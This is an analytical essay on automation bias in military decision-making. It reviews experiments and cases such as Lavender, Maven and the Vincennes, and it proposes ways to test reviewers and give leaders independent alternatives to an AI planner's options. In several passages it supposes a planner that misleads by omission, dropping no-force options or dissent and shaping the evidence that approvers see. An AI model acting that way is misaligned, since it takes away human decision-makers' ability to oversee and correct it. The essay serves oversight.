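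The results are encouraging about the cadets but don't show that military training protects people from deferring too much to machine advice. West Point selects its students, fewer than half of those invited took part, and the cadets answered three years after the public, when AI was more familiar. The cadets' task of identifying aircraft is also not much like a president's decision about going to war.

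### Seeing for oneself

Australian researchers found even less deference. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 trainee officers short films of a stranger approaching friendly troops. The stranger carried a weapon in some films and a phone or camera in others. The trainees controlled a simulated gun and were allowed to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some films had labels like those object-recognition software produces, and these labels could be right or wrong.

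The labels made no detectable difference to the trainees' decisions. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees gave the labels little weight because they were confident in what they saw. With 81 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, but the result fits poorly with the idea that people automatically obey a machine.

Colin Holbrook and colleagues found in 2024 that people often deferred to a robot's advice in simulated decisions to kill, even though the advice was random. In each of two experiments, participants briefly saw images of people marked as enemies or civilians. They then had to say from memory whether a given image had shown an enemy or a civilian, and decide whether to fire a missile. The robot gave its opinion, and participants could then change their answer. When it disagreed with them, they reversed their judgment in 58% of cases in the first experiment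 and 67% in the second, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%.

These percentages cover only cases of disagreement, so they are not directly comparable with the 8.3% and 18.2% from the aircraft experiment. Still, a plausible reason for the gap is that Holbrook's participants could not look at the image again, whereas the cadets had the aircraft and the guide in front of them. A robot with a face may also be more persuasive than a line of text, though making the robot look more human had only a modest effect.

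People do not always defer to machine advice that is hard to check. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, tested Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system. According to the abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), its two experiments had 2,015 participants and found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Shereshevsky explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system, but that more detailed information removed this difference.

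Leaders deciding on war might be even warier of machines, if high stakes increase wariness, but they could still trust them too much. The experiment compared approval of the same kind of strike from two sources, so it doesn't show whether people trusted either source too much. A leader may also never learn which parts of a briefing came from a machine. If an officer presents the planner's summary as the staff's own assessment, the leader will probably trust it as much as Israeli participants trusted human intelligence. The effect of detail can also be helpful or harmful, because in a headquarters with one AI planner, the planner would supply the detail too.

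In the West Point experiment, people formed a view before they saw the advice, and they could look at the aircraft themselves. An approver who starts from a planner's summary has no earlier view to defend and sees the adversary only through that summary. The deference rates from that experiment therefore can't be assumed to hold for an AI planner. Deference may well be more common without those two protections, and Holbrook's results suggest this for one of them. But none of these experiments tested a planner that also writes the evidence the approver sees. Deference would also be hard to define in that case, because the approver may have no separate judgment to give up.

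### Knowledge, trust and expertise

Governments often propose to train officials in the limits of AI. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), the survey that supplied the public group, gives some idea of what to expect from such training. It covered 9,000 people in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Those with the least background in AI switched their answers after AI advice in about 20% of rounds. The rate was 25% among people with moderate knowledge and 16% among those with the most.

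Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they know. A minister given a one-hour briefing on AI might then be more willing to accept a planner's advice than one given none. The differences are small, though, and the rates count good switches along with bad ones, so the most knowledgeable people may have turned down some advice that would have helped them. In the later comparison with cadets, background in AI did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice.

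Participants also switched more when the task was harder, and less when they had done well during practice. A head of government facing an adversary for the first time has a hard task and no successful practice at it, which are both reasons to defer.

Researchers have studied senior officers' attitudes less. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. In a conjoint experiment, he asked them to judge invented systems with randomly varied features, so that he could estimate how much each feature mattered. The officers trusted AI more in high-level decisions if it had a non-lethal purpose, high precision and some human control. International oversight and an expected balance between protecting people and completing the mission also raised their trust.

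An AI planner that only writes briefings, gives exact percentages and leaves the decision to a human has the technical features these officers favoured. So they might trust it more than an autonomous weapon, even though its advice could start a war.

Lushenko wrote in *Trust but verify* (January 2024) that servicemembers questioned the merits of working with machines in a hypothetical war against a near-equal rival, but in the report by Erskine he wrote that soldiers generally trust AI, subject to conditions. The two statements are compatible if the conditions are strict enough, but neither shows what an officer would do when the machine was wrong. In the aircraft experiment, people's stated beliefs about AI did not significantly predict whether they followed its mistakes.

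Expertise in the task may help less than people would hope. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) showed 290 people in Britain sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. Some worked alone, some received recommendations that were right 70% of the time, and some received only tools for exploring the evidence. Benk and Miller used signal detection theory to separate how well people could tell whether the theme was present from how much evidence they needed before saying yes.

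Let *H* be the share of real themes a person recognizes and *F* the share of false ones they accept. If *Z* converts a proportion to a position on the normal curve, then

sensitivity = *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*), and

threshold = −½ [*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)].

Recommendations lowered the threshold by 0.19 compared with working alone, and recommendations with explanations lowered it by 0.34. Overall accuracy did not change significantly. The tools without a recommendation had no significant effect on the threshold.

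A made-up example shows how accuracy can hide such a change. Suppose an analyst judges a long series of border crises, half of which end in an attack. The analyst recognizes 80% of the attacks and gives false alarms in 12% of the other cases, and so is right 84% of the time. If the threshold falls by 0.34, the analyst recognizes 88% of the attacks, but the false alarm rate rises to 20%. The analyst is still right 84% of the time but now recommends many more needless strikes.

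Participants who knew more about the task were better at telling real themes from false ones, but knowledge had no effect on the threshold. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices. Their experts were members of the public who did well on word puzzles, not trained analysts, so the result suggests a risk for an intelligence agency but doesn't establish one. Explanations lowered the threshold without significantly improving people's ability to tell real themes from false ones. The Israeli researchers, by contrast, report that explanations led people to evaluate the system's recommendations more thoughtfully.

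### The dispute over Lavender

Evidence from real wars is harder to interpret, because most of it comes from interviews with people whose records outsiders can't inspect. The best-known case is Lavender, an Israeli system that rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to an armed group. In April 2024 the magazine +972 published the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants, and that reviewers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each, mainly to confirm that the target was male. They also said officers knew that about 10% of the identifications were wrong.

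The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. An article in the legal journal *JUSTICE* likewise argues that AI tools do not change the military's basic principle that only a commander can make the final decision to use force. But that principle concerns formal authority, and a commander could satisfy it while spending only 20 seconds on each decision.

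Kahn and colleagues offer another interpretation, based on later reporting by The Washington Post. They think the early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably incorrect, and that the way Israel used Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders had chosen to accept.

If reviewers chose to rely too much on the ratings, they showed automation bias. If commanders told them that a certain rating was good enough, the reviewers were following a policy, and teaching them about automation bias would have changed little. Kahn and colleagues likewise argue that military procedures can cause errors even when no operator is biased, if they require operators to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants. A government could set such a requirement before a war by deciding that any warning above a certain probability justifies a strike.

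Both accounts could be true of different units or months. To settle the matter, investigators would need the system's records, including how many suggestions reviewers rejected and how many accepted suggestions were wrong.

### Maven and Minab

The United States used the Maven Smart System in the 2026 war with Iran. A commentary in War on the Rocks divides 24 hours by the thousand strikes widely reported for one day of that war, and gets about 86 seconds per targeting decision. This figure reflects the pace of the campaign and is not a measured review time. If 40 teams had worked in parallel, each would have had almost an hour per target, and staff could have reviewed many targets before the war began.

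We may learn more about deference from Maven's effect on staff numbers. Before 2026, according to Kahn and colleagues, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven with twenty people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Fewer people have fewer chances to notice that a building's database entry is out of date. The twenty also have less of other people's work to compare with the system's output.

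The strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, would count as a case of deference only if an official investigation found that an AI system had proposed the target and that people had accepted it without proper checks. The use of Maven elsewhere in the campaign does not establish either fact. Outdated intelligence or a human analyst's mistake could lead to the same result, and the investigation would have to rule those out before anyone could blame automation bias.

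All these cases come from wars already under way. A head of government deciding whether to start a war will have far less practice than a targeting cell at catching the machine's mistakes.

### The Vincennes and the Patriots

Ignoring a machine can also kill people. On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas. The crew mistook the airliner for an attacking F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the result.

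The US Navy's investigation found that Aegis had recorded the plane climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian code, while sailors were reporting that it was descending towards the ship and had sent a military one. Investigators thought that stress and expectation had led the crew to distort the data unconsciously. The large screens in the control room did not show altitude, so officers had to read it from a smaller display. The crew acted against correct data, but not necessarily because they distrusted the computer.

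The Vincennes case resembles a decision to start a war more than most targeting cases do, because the ship's captain fired on an aircraft from a country with which the United States was not formally at war. He needed somebody to read the altitude again and tell him it was rising, and an order to be more sceptical of machines would not have helped him.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to the system's faulty identification of aircraft and partly to crews' established practice of defaulting to its automated settings.

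Deferring to a machine is sometimes correct. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, points out that the US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from a carrier, because the computer handles the launch more safely. The Navy has many launches to learn this from, but no government has a comparable record for an AI planner's advice on starting wars, so an approver has no such evidence that deferring to the planner is safe.

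### Measuring deference in service

Militaries could measure how far their own staff defer without relying on journalists or experiments with students. The easiest figure to collect is the rejection rate, the share of a planner's proposals that reviewers turn down. This rate alone doesn't show how far reviewers defer, because a rate of 2% could mean that they approve almost everything without checking it, or that the planner is nearly always right and they catch every mistake.

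Let *e* be the share of proposals with a serious error, *c* the share of those errors that reviewers catch, and *f* the share of sound proposals they wrongly reject. The rejection rate is then

*R* = *ec* + (1 − *e*)*f*.

The table shows four invented headquarters.

| Proposals with errors | Errors caught | Sound proposals rejected | Rejection rate | Faulty proposals approved, as a share of all |
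|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| 20% | 10% | 0% | 2% | 18% |
| 20% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 19.6% |
| 20% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 14% |

The first three cases have the same rejection rate, but reviewers do their job only in the first. In the last, officers reject 30% of good proposals and 30% of bad ones, so they look independent without telling the two apart. A ministry that rewarded high rejection rates could easily produce officers like these.

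Review times have a similar weakness. Very short times are a warning, since twenty seconds is too short to check a disputed intelligence report. But long times are weak evidence of careful review, because a screen can stay open while its reader does something else. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people who explored the evidence without a recommendation took about 49 seconds per puzzle, and those who received only a recommendation took about 29, with no significant difference in accuracy. It would be more informative to check whether reviewers slow down when sources conflict, because someone who spends the same time on every case probably isn't reading them.

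Planting errors in the material people review shows how many they catch. Airport security services have long used software that inserts false images of guns, knives or bombs into X-ray scans of real luggage. The software records whether screeners spot each image, and immediately tells those who do that it was a test. A military headquarters could insert false statements into an AI planner's summaries in the same way, and could mix in sound proposals to see how many its officers reject.

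Together with the ordinary rejection rate, these tests would reveal how often the planner itself goes wrong, because rearranging the formula gives

*e* = (*R* − *f*) / (*c* − *f*).

Suppose officers reject 40% of planted errors, 4% of sound proposals, and 7.6% of the proposals the planner actually makes. The planner's error rate is then (7.6 − 4) / (40 − 4), or 10%. Officers miss 60% of those errors, so 6% of everything the planner proposes is both faulty and approved. The calculation works only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones. It also can't be done when officers reject faulty and sound proposals at the same rate, because the denominator is then zero.

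Planted errors can also keep reviewers alert. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that people searching cluttered images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff later found that much of this effect came from hasty answers, which people corrected if given the chance. Kahn and colleagues cite reviews of earlier research in which people made more automation errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A better planner's remaining mistakes could therefore be harder to catch.

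A headquarters would need quite a few tests, because an officer who misses 10% of errors still has about a 35% chance of catching ten planted errors in a row. It takes 29 in a row to bring that chance below 5%. Targeting staff could complete 29 tests in a few days, but a president may decide on war once or twice in a term. The tests would therefore have to cover the officials who prepare the president's briefings, and the president or a stand-in would take part in occasional exercises.

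Nobody should plant a false attack warning in a live command system. In 1979, fighters took off after a test scenario got into NORAD's displays. Exercises on separate equipment are safer, but people who know they are in an exercise look harder for tricks, so the results will probably overstate how well people catch false warnings.

The tests would also have to cover omissions, because a planner can mislead by leaving something out, and an officer who catches every false statement could still miss that. An airport test checks whether screeners notice something added, such as a gun in a suitcase. Here, testers could instead remove a workable no-force option from the option set, delete an analyst's dissent from the summary, or leave out the reason for a deadline, and then see whether anyone asked about it.

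## Giving decision-makers independent alternatives

An officer who notices that the planner has left out a no-force option can ask it for one. That may work, but whatever kept the option out the first time may do so again. It is safer to get an independent alternative, meaning an option from people or systems that did not see the planner's options and do not rely on its summaries.

Suppose the planner in the border crisis has mistaken an exercise for preparations to attack. It could then list mostly strikes, summarize only the alarming signs and set a deadline of midnight. The leader has somebody check each of these, and each check misses a fault 20% of the time. If the checkers use separate sources, all three miss in 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of cases. If they all work from the planner's output, whatever misleads one will probably mislead the others, and the figure can approach the 20% for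 a single check.

Most real arrangements fall between those extremes. Let *c* be the share of cases in which the three checks depend on the same thing, and so succeed or fail together. The chance that all three miss is then

0.2*c* + 0.008(1 − *c*).

If *c* is only 0.1, the result is 2.7%, more than three times the figure for separate sources. Adding a fourth check with the same overlap would lower it to 2.1%, while keeping three checks and halving the overlap would lower it to 1.8%. A government may therefore gain more by finding out what its checkers share, such as a translation or search tool, than by hiring more of them.

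### A procedure for the border crisis

The procedure below combines practices from intelligence analysis, medicine and cabinet government. The evidence is about each practice separately, and nobody appears to have tested them together.

1. Before seeing any options, the leader writes down the aims and the outcomes that would be unacceptable.
2. A separate team writes its own options from the source reports, without seeing the planner's list.
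3. A clerk puts both lists into one format, in random order and without a ranking.
4. A named official argues for the best no-force option.
5. Before signing, the approver records why the best rejected option lost.

In the border crisis, the leader might write that the aim is to prevent an invasion and keep the army intact, and that a war over a misread exercise is unacceptable. If the planner has been working towards "destroy the forces massing at the border", anyone who compares the two statements can see why dispersal is missing from its list. Leaders may resist writing down their aims, because vague aims hold a cabinet together and documents leak. Leaders also learn what they want partly by seeing what is possible, so the procedure can let them change the aims later if they record the date and reason.

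Even a separate team of ordinary skill could improve the leader's options. The planner offered a full strike, a limited strike and doing nothing, and the leader chose the limited strike, worth 50 points out of 100. If the team picked three of the six possible options at random, it would have an 80% chance of including at least one of dispersal (worth 80 points) and the private warning (worth 75). If the team instead read the planner's menu and refined it, the leader would still end up with an option worth 50.

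Using the same format for every option matters because strike plans usually arrive with maps and timings, while diplomatic ideas arrive as a sentence. The page for the private warning would name who calls whom, what they offer, how long a reply should take and which replies would be reassuring. The planner must not do the formatting, because it would then be describing options that compete with its own. The clerk could also hide who wrote each page until the leader has made a first choice. The West Point cadets gave more weight to an adviser when they heard that it had been well tested, although that label gave no information about its accuracy.

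The written reason at the end is useful because it shows which claim the decision depends on. If the leader writes "dispersal takes two days and the neighbour may attack tomorrow", an official knows to check "tomorrow" first. It also matters when the leader learns that a reason will be required. In a 1999 review of research on accountability, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that people think more self-critically if they know before deciding that they must justify themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. People asked to justify a choice they have already made mostly defend it.

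### A separate human team

Alexander George's 1972 theory of multiple advocacy is still the best-known case for competing human advisers. Its conditions are balanced resources, a fair referee and enough time. George also listed ways advice to a president goes wrong, such as when nobody argues for an unpopular option, the president depends on a single channel of information, or only a plan's supporters have examined its assumptions. A single AI planner could cause all of these problems at once.

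George's condition of balanced resources is the hardest to meet, because a planner can produce hundreds of detailed options while a human team is still reading. The referee would have to give the team its own analysts, its own software, and guaranteed time with the leader. George based his theory on reasoning from historical cases, and its effect has not been measured because nobody can know what a president would have decided with different advice.

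The sociologist Jenny Davis addresses who should be on such a team. In Erskine's report she argues for "experts-in-the-loop", meaning that senior officers, intelligence specialists and others with deep knowledge of the subject should be core decision-makers whenever AI contributes to a decision on force. She would prohibit full automation of these decisions, and she also rejects relying on people whose skills are mainly technical. A technician may see that the planner's probabilities are unreliable, but somebody who has studied the neighbour's army for years will know that it puts up field hospitals every autumn, and can judge which offer the neighbour's government could accept.

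Davis wants these experts to learn the basics of how AI works and governments to keep training and assessing them in their own fields. Her brief argues for this but reports no experiment. Benk and Miller's results with word puzzles suggest that expertise alone may not protect people from a machine's influence, so the experts should write down their own options before they see the planner's.

Even a fully separate team can be wrong, as happened in the United States in 1976. Critics had complained that the CIA was underestimating the Soviet Union, so its director, George H. W. Bush, let panels of outsiders write competing assessments from the same classified intelligence. The best-known panel, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, was called Team B. It argued that CIA analysts counted weapons and assumed that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. Team B believed those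 leaders were seeking superiority and thought they could fight and win a nuclear war.

Team B had its own members, its own reading of the evidence and its own conclusions, several of which were badly wrong. It projected about 500 Soviet Backfire bombers by early 1984, roughly twice as many as the Soviet Union turned out to have. When it found no sign of a new Soviet method for detecting submarines without sound, it suggested that one might exist anyway. Pipes had a fair point about analysts who assume that an adversary thinks as they do. But according to the CIA's own later review, the agency was already overstating how fast Soviet forces would modernize, so Team B was pushing the CIA's estimates further in the wrong direction.

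The organizers had chosen members who already believed that the CIA was too relaxed about the Soviet threat. We can calculate the effect of such selection in the border crisis, where the leader puts the probability of attack at 0.5 after the planner's warning. A balanced second team that recognizes 80% of attacks and gives false alarms in 20% of other cases would raise the probability to 0.8 by agreeing with the warning. If the leader instead picks people who expect the worst, and they recognize 95% of attacks but give false alarms in 76% of other cases, their agreement raises it only to 0.56. If they think no attack is coming, it falls to 0.17. A hawkish team's reassurance should therefore change the leader's estimate much more than its alarm does, and the reverse is true for a dovish team.

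A government could reduce this problem by fixing the team's membership before a crisis, or drawing it by lot from a list of qualified people, so that nobody can choose members for the answer they will give. It also has to decide where the team sits. Leaders can easily ignore a team in a distant office, but a team that works beside the planners every day may come to think as they do. After the official inquiry into the Iraq war criticized groupthink in London, Britain's Ministry of Defence published a handbook in 2018 that encourages staff to challenge plans and use red teams. In 2022 the ministry set up an office for net assessment and challenge.

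### A second AI model

A second model could write a rival option set in minutes, but it might make the same mistakes as the first, even if it came from another company. Engineers once assumed that programs written by different people would fail independently. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption with 27 programs that students at two universities had written separately from one specification. Each program was meant to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The programs rarely failed, but in a million tests two or more of them failed on the same input over 1,200 times, far more often than if their errors had been independent. Different students had made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem.

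Language models show a similar pattern. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers of 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them on different designs. A government that bought the two best planners on the market might therefore get two that make many of the same errors.

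Kim and colleagues also tried using one model to grade others. The grader scored weaker models too high because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. A second model that reviewed the planner's work would likewise approve errors that it shared with the planner.

Some of this overlap may reflect the exam questions more than the models. Wrong answers in an exam are often chosen to tempt people, so two careful humans would also agree on them more often than chance. Forecasting is closer to an approver's problem. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for probabilities on 568 questions from a forecasting website. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they rise and fall together. Spiro compares this with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

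The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. He measures error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. By this measure, two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, even if they had reasoned independently. His finding that all three models tended to overestimate the chance of the event they were asked about may matter more here. If AI planners also overestimate the chance that a neighbour will attack, averaging the forecasts of three of them won't remove the false alarms.

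The cost of correlation is easy to calculate for estimates that a staff averages. If *n* estimates have errors of similar size, and each pair has correlation *r*, together they are worth as much as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) gives a correlation of 0.591 between different small models making rough numerical estimates, so 30 estimates from different models are worth only 1.65 independent ones. With Spiro's 0.77, three models are worth 1.2. Three human analysts with a correlation of 0.2 are worth 2.1. Adding more models hardly helps, because the total can never exceed 1/*r*.

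Averaging and voting can also discard a correct answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models answered legal questions, and for 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right. A majority vote was right on only 84.3%, worse than the best single model's 90.5%. When models failed, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A staff using several planners should therefore show the leader the options on which the planners differ rather than merge them into a consensus, though someone still has to recognize the good one.

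Giving the same model a new role is likely to help even less. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that changing the model had the largest effect on whether programs failed on the same inputs, while rewording the prompt had a negligible effect. Failures overlapped most on unusual inputs, and a crisis that could start a war would be one. Some pairs of models were much less alike than others, so testers could look for a planner and a rival that fail on different cases. Even such a pair would still share some failures. All 67 models in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) missed the same 17 of 330 maths problems.

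None of these tests measured whether models leave out the same options in a crisis, and listing options is a different task from answering a question. Jensen and colleagues found large differences between models in how often they chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons, so a second model may well rank options differently. The evidence for treating two models' agreement as confirmation is much weaker. A second model may be most useful for drafting what the human team comes up with. Once a diplomat has thought of the private warning, the model could write a full page on it within minutes. It must work from the team's notes and the source reports, because a model that reads the planner's summary is no longer independent of the planner, no matter who built it.

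### An assigned critic

Appointing someone to argue against the plan takes little time and few resources, and the critic needs only the information the leader has already seen. The main doubt is whether an assigned critic has the same effect as one who actually disagrees with the plan.

In 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared sincere dissent with assigned devil's advocacy. Small groups discussed a personal-injury case while one member argued against the majority. In some groups that member appeared sincere, and in others the group knew the member was playing devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter led people to produce more solutions, and more original ones, than any of three versions of the assigned role. People may think harder about a view when they wonder why somebody would accept being unpopular for it.

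Assigned critics can still be better than none. In a 1986 experiment by David Schweiger and colleagues, groups with a devil's advocate made better recommendations on a business case than groups that sought consensus, although the consensus groups were more satisfied. The two studies are compatible because one compares a role-player with a sincere opponent and the other compares a role-player with no opponent. For the border crisis, they suggest choosing the advocate for the no-force option from among the officials who prefer it. If nobody does, the leader should still assign someone to argue for it, but expect less benefit.

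Software could also play devil's advocate. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a language model did this in group decisions. One junior participant felt less isolated because the software also disagreed with the group. Similarly, a junior analyst who doubts that an attack is coming might find it easier to speak after software has raised the same doubt. But participants described the software's effect on the outcome as subtle, and another participant thought it wasn't worth the effort if the decision stayed the same.

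La Rosa and Beretta, in *Frictional AI in Joint Cognitive Systems*, describe a related design in which one or more systems present arguments for opposing options so that people have to weigh them. They caution that researchers have tested such designs mostly on one person with one system, and that the designs may work differently in a large organization. Users can also become frustrated, or so used to the objections that they stop noticing them.

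A more basic weakness is that a critic, human or machine, can attack the plans on the planner's list but can't offer replacements without other sources. A strong case against the limited strike might move the leader to choose the full strike or do nothing.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

The approver's own judgment is the only source of alternatives that needs no extra staff. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested whether making people think first helps them resist bad advice. Its 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, and had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a replacement. A simulated AI gave them advice that was wrong on about a quarter of the questions. Some participants saw the advice immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to ask for it.

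The table shows what happened on the questions where the AI had picked the wrong ingredient.

| Condition | Found the right ingredient | Followed the AI's mistake |
|---|---|---|
| AI advice shown immediately | 8% | 64% |
| Answer first, wait or ask | 27% | 48% |
| No AI | 49% | – |

Making people think first more than tripled their success in these cases, but they still did much worse than people who had never seen the AI's advice. The three methods did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is better than a pause. Across all questions, with good and bad advice combined, making people think first made no difference to accuracy. People also gave the worst ratings to the designs that protected them most, so a busy leader would probably try to skip this step.

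Later work found that people who decide before seeing an AI's advice can also make less use of good advice. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) compared radiology sessions in which participants saw the AI's finding at the start with sessions in which they first recorded a provisional answer. Those who answered first agreed less with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and were less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with it. Surprisingly, recording an answer took no extra time overall. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) cites earlier studies in which experts who decided first used AI advice less, even though the AI was more accurate.

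People seem to defend answers they have already committed to. In a crisis, a leader who writes "strike" before the briefing may dismiss good evidence that the neighbour is only holding an exercise. The procedure therefore asks the leader to record aims and unacceptable outcomes instead of a provisional decision. The leader can then check the planner's options against those aims without being tied to one course of action. This advantage is a plausible inference, since no experiment has compared recording aims with recording a provisional decision.

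The order of reading may also matter. *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries of customer reviews influenced shoppers most when they saw the summary first, and much less once they had read some reviews. A leader could apply this finding by reading two or three source reports before the planner's brief. This would take ten minutes, though the effect may not carry over from shopping to war.

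The approver's prior judgment is less independent if the planner helped shape it. A leader who has read the planner's summaries every morning for a month will write down aims and fears that come partly from the planner. Aims recorded before the planner was in use, or before the crisis, are safer to rely on.

AI could help the approver think without telling them what to do. In Erskine's report, the philosopher Karina Vold argues for systems that support human memory, attention, planning and reasoning instead of acting on their own. She thinks people overlook such tools and that leaders who use them well could gain a real advantage. In the border crisis, such a tool might find every earlier autumn exercise in the archives, or draw a diagram of which facts each option depends on. Zhang, Liu and Hußmann (2021), in *Forward Reasoning Decision Support*, argue for a similar approach, in which the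 user works through the task with the system instead of judging a finished answer and its explanation. Benk and Miller's results give this some support, since recommendations lowered people's standard of evidence and exploratory tools had no clear effect on it.

Vold herself warns that these tools expose people to new kinds of influence and can weaken their skills and moral judgment. She wants governments to regulate and continually monitor them. A search tool steers its user through what it finds, and one that shares the planner's index will miss the same documents. Some supporters of AI aids would also let software narrow the courses of action that a hurried staff develops. A machine would then be screening the options again, and that is the step where the leader in the border crisis lost the most.

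### Choosing between the four

The next table compares the four sources of alternatives.

| Source | What it can add | What it may share with the planner | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate human team | New options and its own reading of the evidence | Sensors, translations, the bias of whoever picked the team | A night to several days |
| Second AI model | Fully drafted options | Training data and blind spots | Minutes |
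| Assigned critic | Objections to the listed options | The planner's list and evidence | Under an hour |
| Approver's prior judgment | Aims and limits | Earlier briefings | Minutes |

A separate human team is the best of these options when there is time, because only it can both think of a missing option and discover that the summary is wrong. Having the leader write down their aims takes so little effort that it belongs in every version. A second model is useful for assistance but unreliable as independent confirmation. Assigning someone to act as a critic is worthwhile mainly when no one who sincerely disagrees is available.

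### What independence costs

A separate team delays the decision less if it starts when the planner does, because the delay is then only the difference between their finishing times. That difference may still be a day, since the planner finishes in seconds. Whether the leader can wait a day depends on the deadline, which somebody outside the planning staff should have checked.

Secrecy is a harder problem, because each additional person who knows about a possible attack might reveal it, and an adversary who hears of a planned strike may move first. Governments therefore tell few people, which can exclude those most able to find faults in the plan. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the CIA kept its own intelligence analysts out of the planning, and the officials who had designed the operation also judged its chances. A somewhat larger group can still keep a secret. During the Cuban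 Missile Crisis, Kennedy's group of about 15 argued for six days before he told the public. A small permanent team with the necessary clearances would carry less risk than outsiders called in at the last moment.

The loss of skilled planners could eventually make the procedure impossible. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) brings together evidence that people lose skills when software does part of their work. As financial professionals relied more on AI, they reported knowing less about their customers' data and about how to do tasks unaided. Auditors who had worked mainly with support software performed audit tasks worse than colleagues with similar experience. New staff may never acquire the skill. Students with an AI assistant gave good feedback on each other's work, but their comments became shorter and more generic once the assistant was removed.

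Buijsman and colleagues draw on civilian work, and some of their evidence is self-reported. The mechanism would apply to military staffs too, and a staff that has spent ten years editing a planner's options may be unable to write its own. To prevent this, a government has to pay people to practise planning without the software, perhaps in one exercise out of four. Officials looking for savings will think those people duplicate work the software does in seconds.

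Officials may also write alternatives only for show. A ministry that knows what the leader wants can meet the requirement with two paragraphs on diplomacy, and the strike will then look better because it was compared with an alternative. A reviewer could ask whether the leader could order each option tonight, how many hours staff spent on it and whether any official supports it. If leaders never choose the team's options in years of exercises, either the planner is very good or the team has become a formality, and planted-error tests could help show which.

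No procedure can make a leader heed alternatives. Trump heard real ones before the war with Iran and ordered the attack anyway. A separate team can also propose something more violent than the planner did. Even so, a written reason for rejecting the best alternative gives a legislature something more specific to examine than a president's assurance that "all options were considered."

### An hour, or several days

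Within an hour, a government can use only a reduced version, and most of the work for it has to happen in peacetime. Diplomats and officers would write no-force options in advance for the likeliest crises, and the leader would approve a statement of aims once a year. In the border crisis, the hour might go as follows:

- **First five minutes.** The leader confirms or changes the statement of aims. Nobody in the room has opened the planner's list.
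- **Next half-hour.** An officer, a diplomat and an intelligence analyst on permanent duty adapt the prepared options, with a second AI model as drafter. The analyst telephones the sensor operators about the one claim that matters most.
- **Next ten minutes.** A clerk puts all the options into one format.
- **Last quarter of an hour.** The advocate for the no-force option speaks, the leader chooses, and the leader writes one sentence on why the best rejected option lost.

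Prepared options won't fit the real crisis exactly, and three people can't read forty source reports in half an hour. This version can show the leader a missing option, but it can't properly test the summary. It is good enough for choosing a precaution such as dispersing the army, but it is a weak basis for starting a war unless separate sensors already show an attack under way.

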